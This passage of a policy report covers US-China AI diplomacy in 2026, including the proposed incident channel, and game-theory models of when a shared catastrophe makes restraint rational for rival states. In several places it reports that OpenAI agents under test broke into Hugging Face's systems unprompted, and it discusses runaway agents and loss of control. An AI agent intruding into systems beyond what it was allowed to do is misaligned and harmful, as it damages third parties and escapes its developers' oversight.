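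Støre gave a different explanation. He told the Norwegian newspaper VG that he and Stubb had launched the Call in response to concerns from people at AI companies (Anews, *Norway, Finland propose international body to oversee AI development*, 2026). The G20 meeting supports his account, because ministers there endorsed the American position when they knew about the break-in but had not yet heard the September warnings. Warnings had also had an effect at Bletchley without any accident. The General Assembly meets every September, so leaders would have been in New York with speeches to give whatever had happened in July.

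Without the incidents, the warnings would probably still have led to an appeal, perhaps signed by fewer leaders, but the Security Council meeting seems less likely. France would have had to argue that a speculative danger threatened international peace, without testimony from an attacked company or the panel's account of a real case. The incidents also made the executives more believable. In June a sceptic could say that Altman and Amodei were advertising their products, and Gizmodo noted that both companies were expected to go public that year. After July they were also describing something that had happened to another company.

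Growing capabilities alone would most likely have led to more domestic restrictions on particular models, like those Washington imposed in June. Governments can address worries about capabilities with export controls, without talking to each other. But it is hard to imagine capabilities growing without incidents, because more capable agents also cause more of them. If models became much stronger in a year with no public incidents, companies might have contained them well, or nobody might have noticed the incidents. Hugging Face noticed its incident, but a less expert victim might not have.

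### Is attention already fading?

Some signs of it had appeared by the end of November. Fewer governments signed the Paris Declaration than the Call, although it committed them to more, and the French included companies as signatories, so the two lists aren't strictly comparable. Russia's draft on development and access divided the UN more sharply than any other AI text that month, and the arguments over it that CNews and EconoTimes describe were about monopolies and the UN's role, not escaping agents. The official subject of the meeting on 15 December is "responsible AI", which could cover almost anything.

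Other scheduled reports and meetings will bring the subject back whether or not leaders are still worried. The panel reports every year, and the next Global Dialogue is in May 2027. Britain takes over the G20 presidency from the United States in 2027. Its foreign secretary, Ed Miliband, told the Security Council that AI would be at the centre of that presidency, according to Hürriyet Daily News' *AI chiefs press UN for global safety rules* (2026). The British presidency gives opponents of the Carolina Principles a chance to reopen them within a year.

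Eleven weeks is too short to measure a decline. After Bletchley, the French took about six months to settle on a theme that left out catastrophe, and at eleven weeks nobody outside the preparations would have seen the change coming. Two events in December could show a decline sooner. The G20 leaders could adopt the Carolina Principles without mentioning the summer's incidents, even though several of them have since signed appeals for international oversight. On 15 December, governments could ask for negotiations on Singapore's convention, or they could make speeches about responsible AI and leave the convention for May.

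## What have the United States and China agreed on, and why?

On 24 September 2026, the morning after the Security Council's debate, Donald Trump posted that he wanted to leave AI "exactly where it is" and that China felt the same. He added, "Our guardrail is the DOJ!" (the Department of Justice). The next night the White House announced that he and Xi Jinping had agreed to set up a channel for AI incidents and hold a dialogue on AI's risks and benefits. Roytburg (2026), in *The U.S. and China are quietly talking AI guardrails*, had already noted that the administration's public posture differed from its private diplomacy.

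Since 2024 the two governments have repeatedly agreed to talk about AI, and have said that humans should keep control of some military decisions. Neither has accepted a limit on the models its companies build. Some of the outcomes appear only in one side's account.

| Meeting | American account | Chinese account |
|---|---|---|
| Geneva, May 2024 | "Candid and constructive" talks | "In-depth, professional, and constructive" talks |
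| Lima, November 2024 | Humans must control decisions to use nuclear weapons | Chinese analysts describe the same commitment |
| Beijing, May 2026 | Nothing on AI in the White House fact sheet; remarks about guardrails in interviews | The leaders agreed to hold a government dialogue on AI |
| Washington, September 2026 | An incident channel and a "Super Intelligence Dialogue" | An incident channel and a "China-US AI Dialogue" |
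| Shenzhen, November 2026 | Remarks by Trump and his Treasury secretary on "joint guardrails" and military decisions | A written call to guard against safety risks and keep AI under human control |

### Geneva and Lima, 2024

American and Chinese officials held their first formal talks on AI in Geneva on 14 May 2024, a week before the Seoul summit. The talks produced no joint statement, project or rules, according to Geopolitechs' *China Announces New U.S.-China AI Dialogue After Trump Visit*. The Americans complained about misuse of AI, including by China, and the Chinese complained about export controls on AI chips.

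The two delegations seem to have come for different reasons. The Chinese foreign ministry's North America department led China's delegation, while the agencies that usually negotiate on AI only supported it. Geopolitechs infers that China saw the talks mainly as a way to stabilize its overall relationship with the United States, much as it had used climate talks. The White House National Security Council and the State Department led the US delegation, which suggests a narrower interest in security.

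In November 2024 Joe Biden and Xi met in Lima and affirmed the need for human control over decisions to use nuclear weapons. Geopolitechs calls this the first time the two countries' leaders had formally agreed that AI should not decide on a nuclear strike. Under the agreement, either military can still use AI for tasks such as detecting incoming missiles, as long as a person decides whether to launch.

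A newsletter article, *China-US launch AI dialogue. Chinese experts are cautiously optimistic*, credits the Geneva talks with producing the nuclear statement. That is plausible, though the two presidents might have agreed on something so uncontroversial without preparatory talks. The dialogue then stopped. The planned second round never reached the agenda after Trump took office in 2025, according to Fudan University's *Xi-Trump Meeting Recalibrates China–U.S. AI Competition and Cooperation* (2026).

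### Beijing, May 2026

Mythos, a new model from the American company Anthropic, helped restart the conversation. It was unusually good at finding security flaws, and Anthropic gave a limited group access to it in spring 2026. In DigiChina's *What Trump and Xi achieved in Beijing, and what they left unresolved*, Lizzi Lee of the Asia Society explains that Beijing at first suspected American hype, or a pretext for restricting Chinese access. It then began to worry that American firms would build powerful hacking tools and keep them from China, leaving Chinese telecoms and infrastructure exposed.

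Trump and Xi met in Beijing in mid-May. The official American summary, the White House's *President Donald J. Trump Secures Historic Deals with China* (2026), lists 200 Boeing aircraft, farm purchases and two new boards for trade and investment, and does not mention AI. But Trump told reporters on the flight home that he and Xi had talked about "possibly working together for guardrails", according to The Star's *Trump says he discussed AI guardrails, Nvidia’s chips with Xi* (2026). When they asked what kind, he said "standard guardrails". He also told Fox News that guardrails were hard to agree on "when we are competing with each other".

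The first formal announcement came from Beijing on 19 May, when a foreign ministry spokesman said that the leaders had agreed to hold talks between the two governments, as Xinhua's *China, U.S. agree on intergovernmental dialogue on AI* (2026) reported. Scott Bessent, the American Treasury secretary, had been more specific, telling CNBC that he wanted a "protocol" of best practices to stop "non-state actors", such as terrorists and criminals, from getting powerful models.

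Bessent thought talks could begin within four to eight weeks, but they took about four months.

### Washington, September 2026

On 20 September Bessent met the Chinese vice premier He Lifeng in New York and proposed a "notification mechanism" for AI incidents that could affect national security. Chinese state media reported only that the two had discussed issues "relating to AI", according to ABC News' *Bessent* (2026). China's commerce ministry later called the meeting the countries' first dialogue on AI, although they had already held one in Geneva.

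After the presidents met in September, both governments published statements that agree on the main points. The two countries would set up a channel for AI incidents and hold a dialogue on risks and benefits in November. Their militaries would also sign a memorandum on communicating in a crisis, according to ABC News' *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety* (2026). These matching statements make September's outcome the best documented of the 2026 meetings, although the Chinese statement was one page long and neither government defined an incident.

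The statements use different names for the technology. *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (Berkowitz, 2026) quotes the White House as saying that both sides had agreed to refer to AI as "super intelligence" or "SI", Trump's preferred term. The Chinese foreign ministry kept using "AI". Researchers usually reserve "superintelligence" for a hypothetical system far beyond human ability, but Trump uses it for all AI, including ordinary chatbots. The title "Super Intelligence Dialogue" therefore doesn't mean that officials will discuss machines that could overpower humanity.

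The term "superintelligence" has spread through the American government. The State Department used it when it announced the Pax Silica partners' declaration in November, and the Commerce Department's centre for testing models now has it in its name, according to Delo's *Kako bosta velesili krotili umetno inteligenco*.

### Shenzhen, November 2026

Trump and Xi met for about an hour on 19 November, during the Asia-Pacific leaders' summit. Xi said the two countries should coordinate to prevent safety risks and ensure that AI stays under human control, according to The Straits Times' *China’s Xi says US should do ‘right thing’ on Taiwan* (2026). The leaders agreed to draw up an action plan for their relationship as a whole, rather than for AI specifically.

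A day later the United States had not published its own account, according to The Straits Times' *Xi embraces Trump as China’s best option to contain chip row*. Trump instead told reporters at the White House that Xi liked the term "super intelligence", but that "it may be too super", so the two of them were "going to do some joint guardrails". He gave no details of what the guardrails would be or when they would be negotiated, according to KJZZ's *Trump touts meeting with Xi and Putin but offers few results* (2026). His remarks were still a notable change from his post in September.

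Bessent made the most specific claim. He told CNBC the presidents had agreed that humans "should always be involved in any military decisions" that AI makes, and that AI should not act on its own in major military actions. AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026) also quotes him as saying that no "major military operation" should begin without a human. These rules differ because if a commander ordered an attack and drones then chose their own targets, that would satisfy the rule about starting major operations but break the one about any military decision.

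TechRadar's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* reports that neither government has explained how the military understanding would work or be monitored. Xi's public remark about human control was much more general. Neither government has published a text, so the agreement is known mainly through Bessent's interview.

### How an incident channel would work

The channel was not yet operating in mid-November. Communication still relied largely on direct contact between senior officials, according to Reuters' sources, cited by VOA. Even after Shenzhen, The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger* said the two governments had agreed "in principle to explore" such a mechanism, which sounds weaker than the September promise to establish one.

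The idea resembles the Cold War hotline, but the danger is different because the government responsible for an AI incident may not know that anything has happened. The Straits Times' *What to expect from US-China AI safety talks* cites Christopher LaRoche, a researcher writing in the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists*, who asked how Washington or Beijing could assure the other that no deliberate attack was under way if AI agents got into the other's sensitive infrastructure. In July, OpenAI agents broke into Hugging Face's systems without anybody ordering them to.

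Suppose that an American company is testing an agent and it gets into the control network of a Chinese port. Chinese defenders see an intrusion from American servers, and their first guess is likely to be an American spy agency. With a working channel, four things would have to happen before they acted on that guess:

1. The company would notice what its agent had done and tell the US government.
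2. American officials would decide that the event was serious enough to report.
3. They would contact a named Chinese official and explain which system was responsible, when it got in, what it reached and whether the company had stopped it.
4. Chinese investigators would compare this account with their own records and decide whether they believed it.

The first step is already a problem because no federal law requires American developers to report safety incidents or dangerous capabilities to the government, although some states have such laws. Delo adds that the White House's agreement with developers commits them to finding and fixing safety problems, but sets no deadline for reporting and doesn't require them to tell a regulator. OpenAI took days to link the July intrusion to its own testing. If the victim had been a Chinese port, American officials might have had nothing to tell Beijing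 during that time.

Chinese officials have more power over companies but have spread it among several agencies, including the internet regulator and the industry ministry. According to Delo, many of the best technical experts work at institutes that have no authority to demand a company's internal records.

The second step needs a definition of "incident." Stephen Wu, an investment fund founder, asked whether it would mean a stolen model, an AI-enabled intrusion or a market crash. The answer affects who would want to use the channel. If hackers stole an American model and Washington suspected China, reporting the theft through the channel would mean notifying the suspect. An intrusion by a runaway agent is an easier case because the government responsible has a clear interest in explaining itself quickly.

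Wu also asked who would staff each end. Bessent and He Lifeng, both economic officials, have done most of the talking so far. They can probably reach their presidents within the hour, but a finance ministry isn't an obvious place to keep a cyber expert on duty overnight.

Even a prompt call might not be believed, since a spy agency could break into a network and blame an agent that had gone wrong. A warning would be more credible if it came before the victim noticed the intrusion, or if it included detailed records of what the agent did. Those records could also expose the model's abilities and weaknesses, so companies and intelligence agencies would want to withhold them. Testing methods are easier to share, and Bessent said before Shenzhen that he expected to exchange best practices for evaluating advanced models before release.

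### Chips and global rules

The United States kept its chip export controls out of the September talks on AI, according to *The US has proposed an AI incident alert system to China* (Stanciuc, 2026). The dispute over the controls continued, and on 16 November, three days before the presidents met in Shenzhen, the Commerce Department restricted Chinese companies' access to advanced American chips through data centres in other countries. Beijing threatened countermeasures the next day.

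Washington and Beijing disagree about whether the controls help or harm safety. Bessent said American laboratories had to keep their lead because it was the best defence against "dangerous" Chinese models, which he said were being used in cyberattacks. Cai Cuihong, a scholar at Fudan University, warned in May that safety should not become an all-purpose reason for restricting civilian AI, open-source models or cloud services. According to Fudan University's analysis, chips are the easiest way to check whether the two sides are sincere about talking.

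That test gives an ambiguous result because neither government has treated the chips consistently. Washington had cleared about ten Chinese firms to each buy up to 75,000 of Nvidia's second-tier H200 chips. Deliveries stalled, partly because of American conditions on the sales and partly because Chinese officials didn't want their firms to depend on American suppliers. Trump said after Shenzhen that he wanted only "older chips" to go to China.

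Trump's willingness to talk to Xi is fairly consistent with his attack on a "globalist scheme" to control AI, because an incident channel creates no international body and gives no other country a say over American companies. Either government can stop using it. Each president can describe it to his own public as he likes, which he couldn't do with a UN convention.

China is keeping more options open. At Geneva it wanted the UN to play the central role in governing AI, and it has since founded its own organisation in Shanghai. Cai argued that talks with Washington should not turn global governance into a closed club. A private arrangement with the United States would hurt China's efforts to win the support of developing nations.

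### Four motives

The clearest American motive in May was fear of misuse by others. Bessent's protocol targeted terrorists and criminals, and Fudan University's analysts thought this gave both governments a common threat they could accept because it drew attention away from their own conduct. Carnegie Endowment (2026) had made the same case from the American side before the summit, arguing that people could use a model from San Francisco or Shenzhen to cause catastrophic harm anywhere. If Lee is right, Beijing feared what American companies could do as well as what terrorists might do.

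Fear of losing control of AI is harder to establish as a motive. According to The Wire China, American media reported that unexpected behaviour by AI systems was one of three topics planned for the Beijing summit. But the leaders agreed to talk weeks before OpenAI's disclosure in July, so the summer's incidents can't explain the decision to start a dialogue. They may explain why an American proposal changed from keeping models away from terrorists in May to reporting accidents by September.

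The proposal wasn't new either. On 12 May, Xiao Qian of Tsinghua University had warned that one country might mistake another's malfunctioning AI for a deliberate attack, and had suggested joint exercises and communication about AI incidents. Bessent may never have read her article, but the idea was already available to officials when the incidents made it urgent, much as John Kingdon's theory of policy windows would predict.

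Xi has spoken of human control more consistently than Trump, and in September he also called for joint work against "misuse and abuse", according to Xinhua's *Xi calls for translating new vision of China-U.S. relationship into action* (2026). His position may be sincere, but, as Roytburg points out, it also lets Beijing appear the responsible party while Trump rejects regulation.

Trade explains much of the timing. The presidents met three times in 2026, chiefly to manage tariffs, rare earths and farm sales, and Bessent ran both the economic talks and the American side of the AI talks. Their trade truce expires on 10 January 2027. Alicia Garcia Herrero, an economist at the bank Natixis, thinks Beijing values its relationship with Trump because it needs to stop a spiral of new export controls. China gives up little by adding a friendly paragraph about AI to a summit that it wants to succeed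 for other reasons. But the Geneva talks took place without any of this, so trade can't be the only motive.

Bessent openly acknowledged the fourth motive in May, when he said the United States could discuss AI with China because "we are in the lead". Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution similarly thinks that Trump's confidence gives him more room to approve talks. But according to Fudan University, the best American model was only 2.7% ahead of the best Chinese one on a widely used ranking in March 2026. If Washington is willing to talk because it is confident, a strong new Chinese model could end that willingness. It could equally persuade American officials that they need China's cooperation more.

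The two governments' record in 2026 is also a partial test of Nathan Sears's view that rivalry defeats attempts to protect humanity. Relations warmed enough that Xi greeted Trump at the airport with a hug, yet neither government accepted limits on its own developers. This is some evidence that rivalry is not the whole explanation. But Washington tightened its chip rules that same week, so the rivalry continued.

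### Sceptics and optimists

Sarah Kreps, who directs the Tech Policy Institute at Cornell University, told ABC News (*Is the world safer from AI risk after the Trump-Xi summit?*, 2026) that both countries want to avoid a catastrophe but also value AI as a way to compete, which makes bold joint action very difficult. Earlier in September, Trump had told reporters that "whoever wins with AI wins". Chan thinks an AI arms control treaty is very unlikely for the foreseeable future. Zhu Feng of Nanjing University said after Shenzhen that summits would not substantially change relations and that people should not "harbour excessive illusions".

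Optimists mostly accept this but see smaller benefits in the talks. George Chen of the Asia Group, a consultancy, thinks a notification mechanism could set a precedent for other countries. Brookings recommends frequent meetings where technical experts from both governments share research on assessing and reducing risks, without negotiating concessions. Limits on releasing models might follow, but only after years of distrust had eased. Chinese scholars have made similarly modest proposals. Sun Chenghao, also of Tsinghua University, suggested extending the nuclear statement to Britain, France and Russia and working out the detailed controls it lacks.

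The Geneva talks partly support both groups. Within six months, the two leaders had agreed on a statement about nuclear weapons, which is more than the sceptics might have expected. But the talks lapsed after a new president took office in Washington. The present arrangement depends even more on two people. Trump told Xi in Shenzhen, "As long as you and I are in charge ..." Sun judged success by whether summits would build institutions that make such personal intervention unnecessary.

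An incident channel would meet that standard if it had a definition of an incident, a duty officer on each side and a record of test calls. Officials could set it up without either country slowing its AI development. Trump and Xi are due to meet again in Miami in mid-December, and their unresolved issues include tariff cuts and the future of the trade truce.

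## When does a shared danger make restraint rational for rival states?

An incident channel barely weakens Washington or Beijing in their contest over AI, but a limit on development could greatly weaken either of them if the other ignored it. Game theory, the mathematical study of choices whose results depend on what others choose, shows that this risk makes restraint irrational only under certain conditions. People who favour racing often think it always does, however dangerous the technology is, because a government that holds back hands the lead to its rival.

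### Two states and one catastrophe

Suppose two equally matched states each decide whether to race towards much more powerful AI or hold back. If both hold back, each scores 0. A state that races alone gains an advantage worth g = 10, and its rival loses d = 10. If both race, neither gets ahead, and each loses r = 2 in money and added tension. Racing can also cause a catastrophe in which each state loses L = 100. The probability of catastrophe is q if one state races and p if both do. The numbers are arbitrary, and only their relative sizes matter.

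Racing alone is worth g − qL, the advantage minus the expected loss from a catastrophe. Holding back alongside a restrained rival is worth 0. So restraint is the better answer to restraint if

g < qL

Now suppose the rival is already racing. A state that joins in scores −r − pL, and a state that holds back scores −d − qL. Racing is the better answer to racing if

d − r > (p − q)L

The left side, 8 in this example, is the loss a state avoids by keeping up, and the right side is the extra danger it creates by joining the race. The condition includes only the danger that the second racer adds, not the total danger, so a state may still join a race that has already started even when a catastrophe is very likely.

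| Each state's score | q = 0.05, p = 0.10 | q = 0.20, p = 0.25 | q = 0.20, p = 0.50 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both hold back | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| It races alone | 5 | −10 | −10 |
| It holds back while the rival races | −15 | −30 | −30 |
| Both race | −12 | −27 | −52 |
| Stable result | Both race | Both race, or both hold back | Both hold back |

The left-hand column is a prisoner's dilemma. Each state does better by racing whatever its rival does, so both race and end at −12, although both would prefer 0.

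With q = 0.20 and p = 0.25, the states are in an assurance game. Each prefers to hold back if it expects the other to, and to race if it expects the other to race. There are therefore two stable outcomes, mutual restraint at 0 and mutual racing at −27, and both governments prefer the first. If x is the chance that the rival holds back, the average payoff is −30(1 − x) for restraint and −10x − 27(1 − x) for racing, so restraint is better once x exceeds 3/13, or about 23%. If q were 0.11 and p 0.16, racing alone would be only slightly worse than mutual restraint, and x would have to exceed 75%.

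In the right-hand column, the second racer adds so much danger that a state does better to hold back even while its rival races. It loses 30 by holding back and 52 by racing.

The size of the loss can also change which game the states are playing. With q = 0.20 and p = 0.25, an L of 40 produces a prisoner's dilemma, while an L of 170 makes restraint the better choice in every case. This is the best theoretical argument for warning governments about catastrophe, since a warning that raises their estimate of the harm or its likelihood could change what is rational for them to do.

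### When the two governments disagree

Governments act on their own estimates of the danger. Suppose one state believes that q = 0.05 and p = 0.10, while the other believes that q = 0.20 and p = 0.25. The less worried state races whatever its rival does. The more worried state would hold back if its rival did, but it can see that its rival will race. By its own estimate, racing (−27) is then slightly better than holding back (−30), so both race.

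More alarm in the worried state would not produce an agreement. If its government came to believe that p was 0.50, it would hold back, and the other state would race alone, expecting to gain 5. Warnings have to persuade both governments, especially the less worried one.

Honest disagreement among experts about the risk could easily put two governments in different games. In the example, the temptation to race alone disappears once q passes 10%. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues, 2026) cites a survey of more than 2,700 AI researchers in which between 38% and 51% saw at least a 10% chance of outcomes such as a permanent loss of human control. The survey did not ask about the risk from one country racing alone, so the comparison is loose.

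Finke (2026), in *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI*, assumes that the more strongly states believe in large-scale danger, the less they will care about sovereignty and precedent when they design an agreement.

### What people do in the laboratory

Experiments can test whether people respond to a shared danger as the theory predicts. In *The collective-risk social dilemma and the prevention of simulated dangerous climate change*, Milinski, Sommerfeld and colleagues (2008) put students in groups of six and gave each €40. Over ten rounds, each player could pay €0, €2 or €4 into a common account. If the group collected €120, everyone kept what they had left. If it fell short, all the players lost their remaining money with a probability of 90%, 50% or 10%, depending on the group.

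In the experiment, each player started with €40 and risked losing whatever they had left if their group missed a shared target. A player who contributed a fair share of €20 had €20 left. At a 10% risk of loss, a player who contributed nothing could expect to keep €36 even if the group failed, but at a 90% risk, only €4. Groups did respond to the danger, as none reached the target at a 10% risk and one of ten did at 50%. Even at 90%, only five of ten succeeded, though the rest fell only slightly short.

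*Climate negotiations under scientific uncertainty* (Barrett and Dannenberg, 2012) found that groups did better when players knew exactly how much they had to contribute to avoid a shared loss. The experiment put 400 students at the University of Magdeburg into groups of ten. Each player could buy ten chips at €0.10 each and ten more at €1 each, and every chip bought paid €0.05 to each member of the group. If the group bought fewer than 150 chips, everyone lost €15. Before buying, players proposed a group target and pledged their own contributions, but neither was binding.

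| What players knew | Groups that avoided the loss | Average chips bought |
|---|---|---|
| Threshold of 150 chips, loss of €15 | 8 of 10 | 151 |
| Threshold of 150, loss between €10 and €20 | 10 of 10 | 156 |
| Threshold between 100 and 200, loss of €15 | 0 of 10 | 77 |
| Threshold between 100 and 200, loss between €10 and €20 | 0 of 10 | 80 |

Cooperation held up when groups were uncertain about the size of the loss, but it collapsed when they were uncertain about the threshold for avoiding it. Sixteen of the 20 groups that didn't know the threshold bought too few chips to have any chance of avoiding the loss, and the other four still faced at least an 80% risk of it.

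If everyone knows that the threshold is 150 and each player has promised 15 chips, a player who drops out causes the loss for everyone, including himself. But if the threshold could be anywhere between 100 and 200, one more chip within that range reduces the chance of the loss by only one percentage point. That is worth €0.15 to the buyer, plus the €0.05 that every chip pays, while an expensive chip costs €1. The group as a whole gains €2 from the same chip, so the players are back in a prisoner's dilemma.

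Players were also less likely to keep their pledges when the threshold was uncertain. With a known threshold, 98% of players contributed at least what they had pledged, while with a single uncertain threshold, 82% contributed less than they had pledged. Players facing the uncertain threshold also proposed higher group targets than those who knew the threshold, but contributed about half as much.

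The threshold for AI is even less certain than the one in the Magdeburg experiment. The players there at least knew the range it fell in, but nobody knows how capable an AI system has to be before people can't regain control of it. The thresholds that ministers planned at Seoul would have given governments a line to coordinate on, but unlike in the experiment, a company could cross that line slightly and nothing would happen.

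Better science could still help by reducing uncertainty about where a threshold lies. In *On the Sensitivity of Collective Action to Uncertainty about Climate Tipping Points*, Barrett and Dannenberg predicted that cooperation would succeed if this uncertainty was small enough and fail otherwise. Their laboratory experiments strongly supported the prediction. *Threshold uncertainty, early warning signals and the prevention of dangerous climate change*, which reviews these experiments, adds that people cooperate more when they face an uncertain threshold than when they face none. This is a modest argument for telling governments about a tipping point even if nobody can locate it.

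The players in these experiments were partners, though, and none gained power over the others by contributing less. The experiments therefore tested how people respond to a possible common loss when they have no rival to fear.

### Why the logic suits loss of control better than misuse

The two-state example depends on the catastrophe hurting the racer as badly as its rival. Loss of control comes close to meeting this condition. A system that escapes its developers could do as much damage in the country that built it as anywhere else, and winning the race would offer no protection. For this reason, Roussel and colleagues call loss of control a "public cost".

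A government may expect the harm from misuse to fall more unevenly. It might trust its own cyber defences, or think that terrorists would mostly attack other countries. If it puts its own loss at 40 instead of 100, with q = 0.20, racing alone is worth 10 − 8 = 2, and the state again faces a prisoner's dilemma. An engineered pandemic is an exception, because the infection could spread to its own population.

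Misuse also depends more on who can use the models than on how fast they are developed. Two governments that fear terrorists can both tighten access and security while racing as fast as before, which is roughly what the American Treasury secretary proposed to Beijing in May 2026. Fear of misuse is therefore a good reason to cooperate on safeguards, but a weaker reason to accept a limit on development. Some governments may want the dangerous abilities for their own armed forces, in which case the misuse one side fears is part of the advantage the other is racing for.

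Loss of control would give rival states a stronger shared motive for restraint than misuse would, but there is less evidence for it. Criminals and state-linked hackers already misuse AI, while severe loss of control is still hypothetical, so governments may consider it much less likely.

### Models of the AI race

Economists and philosophers have built more detailed versions of this game. They reach different conclusions mainly because they make different assumptions about the catastrophe.

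*Some Simple Economics of AGI* (2026) treats the AI race as a prisoner's dilemma. Its formula for a state's security is the state's own capability minus a multiple of its rival's. The formula leaves out the harm from a catastrophe, so no increase in the danger could give a state a reason to hold back. This may describe how some officials think, but it assumes from the start that a shared danger can't make restraint rational.

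*Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) includes a disaster in its model and finds that making it worse doesn't deter racing. The paper contrasts this with nuclear deterrence, under which a state that doesn't strike first normally survives, so a more destructive war makes a first strike less attractive. In the paper's AI race, the disaster is equally likely whether or not a state waits, so its severity doesn't affect the decision. The two-state example gives the same result if p equals q and the rival is already racing. A state whose rival is holding back is in a different position, because it alone decides whether to create the danger.

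Much depends on how much danger the second racer adds. Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026), in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, think it adds a lot, because a race shortens the time for safety research, encourages secrecy and makes it harder for the two countries to work on safety together. Leopold Aschenbrenner argued almost the opposite, that a country with a healthy lead could use part of it to make its systems safe. If he were right, a careful state could reduce the danger by joining the race, so even a state that cared only about safety would have a reason to race. Rendall and colleagues reply that the Trump administration has shown little concern about whether superintelligence would follow human intentions.

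Fear of the rival can also outweigh the shared danger, as Nathan Sears argued. Rendall and colleagues quote a comparison with the Cold War slogan "Better dead than Red", which ranked defeat below the risk of nuclear war. In the example, even with q = 0.20 and p = 0.50, racing becomes the better response to a racing rival once the loss from defeat exceeds 32. But Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025), in *Against racing to AGI*, question whether the winner could completely dominate the losers. If the stakes are lower than governments think, restraint becomes easier. With q = 0.05 and p = 0.10, reducing the gain from winning from 10 to 4 and the loss from defeat from 10 to 6 would make restraint the better choice whatever the rival did.

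Roussel and colleagues let one state lead and vary how much the winner gains. They find four possible "worlds". Three match the columns of the table, and in the fourth the leader pauses while the state behind races to catch up. They assume that racing carries a 15% risk of catastrophe. For two evenly matched states in a winner-takes-all race, with little doubt about what it takes to build superintelligence, their formulas make mutual restraint stable once the harm from a catastrophe reaches about 1.6 times the value of a safe victory. Racing remains the best response to racing until the harm reaches about 8.9 times that value. Between these thresholds, the states are in an assurance game. If the technology is more uncertain, the thresholds drop to about 0.8 and 2.2, because a state is less sure that cutting corners would win the race.

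Roussel and colleagues also argue that governments increasingly see the danger, which would bring a moratorium closer. They cite the Bletchley and Seoul summits and the safety institutes, but leave out the Paris and New Delhi summit texts, which are evidence against their claim. Two of the researchers work at the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns for a ban on superintelligence until scientists agree that it is safe.

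Fudenberg and Koh (2026), in *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, model two firms choosing over time whether to race or hold back, and think the results might also apply to the United States and China. Safety research advances at a steady speed, and the danger appears when the leading firm gets ahead of it. If the danger is low, the firms race. If it is high, keeping pace with safety research is stable and permanent racing is not. In between, both are stable, as in the assurance game, and one firm can't reach the better outcome by slowing down alone. In one of their examples, a firm is slightly ahead of a rival that always races. Slowing to the speed of safety research until the rival catches up would earn it only about 1.5% less than racing throughout, but that is enough to keep it racing. Faster safety research favours restraint, because firms that wait for it give up less growth.

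### Verification, politics, companies and other countries

The two-state example assumes that each government can see what the other does. Real governments would have to check, but even imperfect checks can deter cheating. In the table's prisoner's dilemma, a state that cheats on an agreement gains 5 if nobody notices, but ends at −12 if its rival finds out in time and races as well. A state would therefore expect to lose by cheating once the chance of timely discovery exceeds 5/17, or about 29%.

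In Fudenberg and Koh's model, a firm can race unnoticed until it releases an AI model. If safety research advances at half the firm's top speed, six months of secret racing gives it a lead equal to three months at top speed, which it keeps after its rival finds out. When the danger is moderate, restraint lasts only if detection comes quickly, but when the danger is high, it lasts however long detection takes.

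Gan (2026), in *Agreements Have a Clock*, shows that verification can also become harder during an agreement. In his example, a leading country and a follower six months behind it both stop building stronger models, but their stock of chips keeps growing, so a cheat could advance faster with every month. A follower that cheated at the start would need 12 months to catch up with the frozen leader, but after two years it would need less than six. As the leader's time to react shrinks, it has to monitor more closely, until monitoring costs more than the pause is worth, which happens after 18.9 months. Halving the cost of monitoring extends the pause to 31.8 months, and doubling it makes an agreement impossible from the start. Gan's inputs come from a scenario in which full-speed development carries a 75% chance of catastrophe, so these durations are illustrations, not forecasts.

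*International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (2025) examines chips that could enforce limits themselves. It calculates that an agreement would hold unless one party thought it had at least a 74% chance of winning the race by breaking it. This assumes victory is worth at most 1.5 times as much as the cooperative outcome. If victory were worth twice as much, defection would become very tempting.

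Nearly all of these models leave out domestic politics. They treat a state as a single player that weighs its own survival, but Roussel and colleagues point out that an American president also plays a four-year electoral game. A leader who expects any catastrophe to come after he leaves office might count only 40% of the loss, which is enough to turn the example's assurance game into a prisoner's dilemma.

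Companies do most of the racing, and their stakes differ from their governments'. The firms in Fudenberg and Koh's model care about a disaster only because it ends their profits, and Fudenberg and Koh note that restraint would be easier if firms counted any of the harm to society. Companies also influence what governments believe. Rendall and colleagues write that much of the lobbying behind the idea of a race with China comes from the technology industry, and that China doesn't yet appear to be racing towards superintelligence. The evidence for the second claim is disputed, since the head of Alibaba has announced a plan to reach superintelligence, with more than $53 billion of investment. In an assurance game, Washington would race if it wrongly believed that Beijing was racing, and Beijing would then have good reason to race as well.

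A third or fourth country with advanced AI would probably make restraint harder, as Roussel and colleagues expect. The least cautious developer might decide the outcome for everyone. Finke imagines an agreement among China and the members of NATO, and a country outside the agreement that buys enough chips to match them. He would let parties withdraw with four months' notice, because the fastest construction of a leading data centre took about four months.

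Having many parties does not necessarily prevent cooperation. Barrett and Dannenberg's ten-member groups usually succeeded when they knew the threshold for triggering the loss, but each group included everyone who could trigger it.

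## What kept earlier agreements about catastrophic dangers alive?

Since 1945, governments have maintained some agreements on shared dangers for decades after the public stopped worrying.

Most people who look to history for guidance on AI look to nuclear weapons. *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (Hatz, 2025) reviews 43 studies that make this comparison. Hatz argues that the differences between the two technologies, which critics often cite against the comparison, can also show that a policy that worked for nuclear weapons would fail for AI. Agreements on nuclear accidents, the ozone layer and pandemics are at least as useful, because they had to deal with private companies and with harm that nobody intends.

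### The Baruch Plan

The first attempt to control nuclear weapons began with better evidence of danger than AI diplomats have had. Atomic bombs destroyed two cities in August 1945, and by December the United States, the Soviet Union and Britain had agreed to set up a UN commission on atomic energy. In March 1946 an American committee led by Dean Acheson and David Lilienthal published a plan, written mainly by the physicist J. Robert Oppenheimer. Under it, an international authority would own all the world's uranium and thorium mines, oversee research and production, look for secret weapons programmes and license peaceful uses. The authority would also have to stay at the forefront of nuclear science, because an agency that only enforced rules might not recognise a new threat, as Summerscales explains in *The Race to Nonproliferation* (2026).

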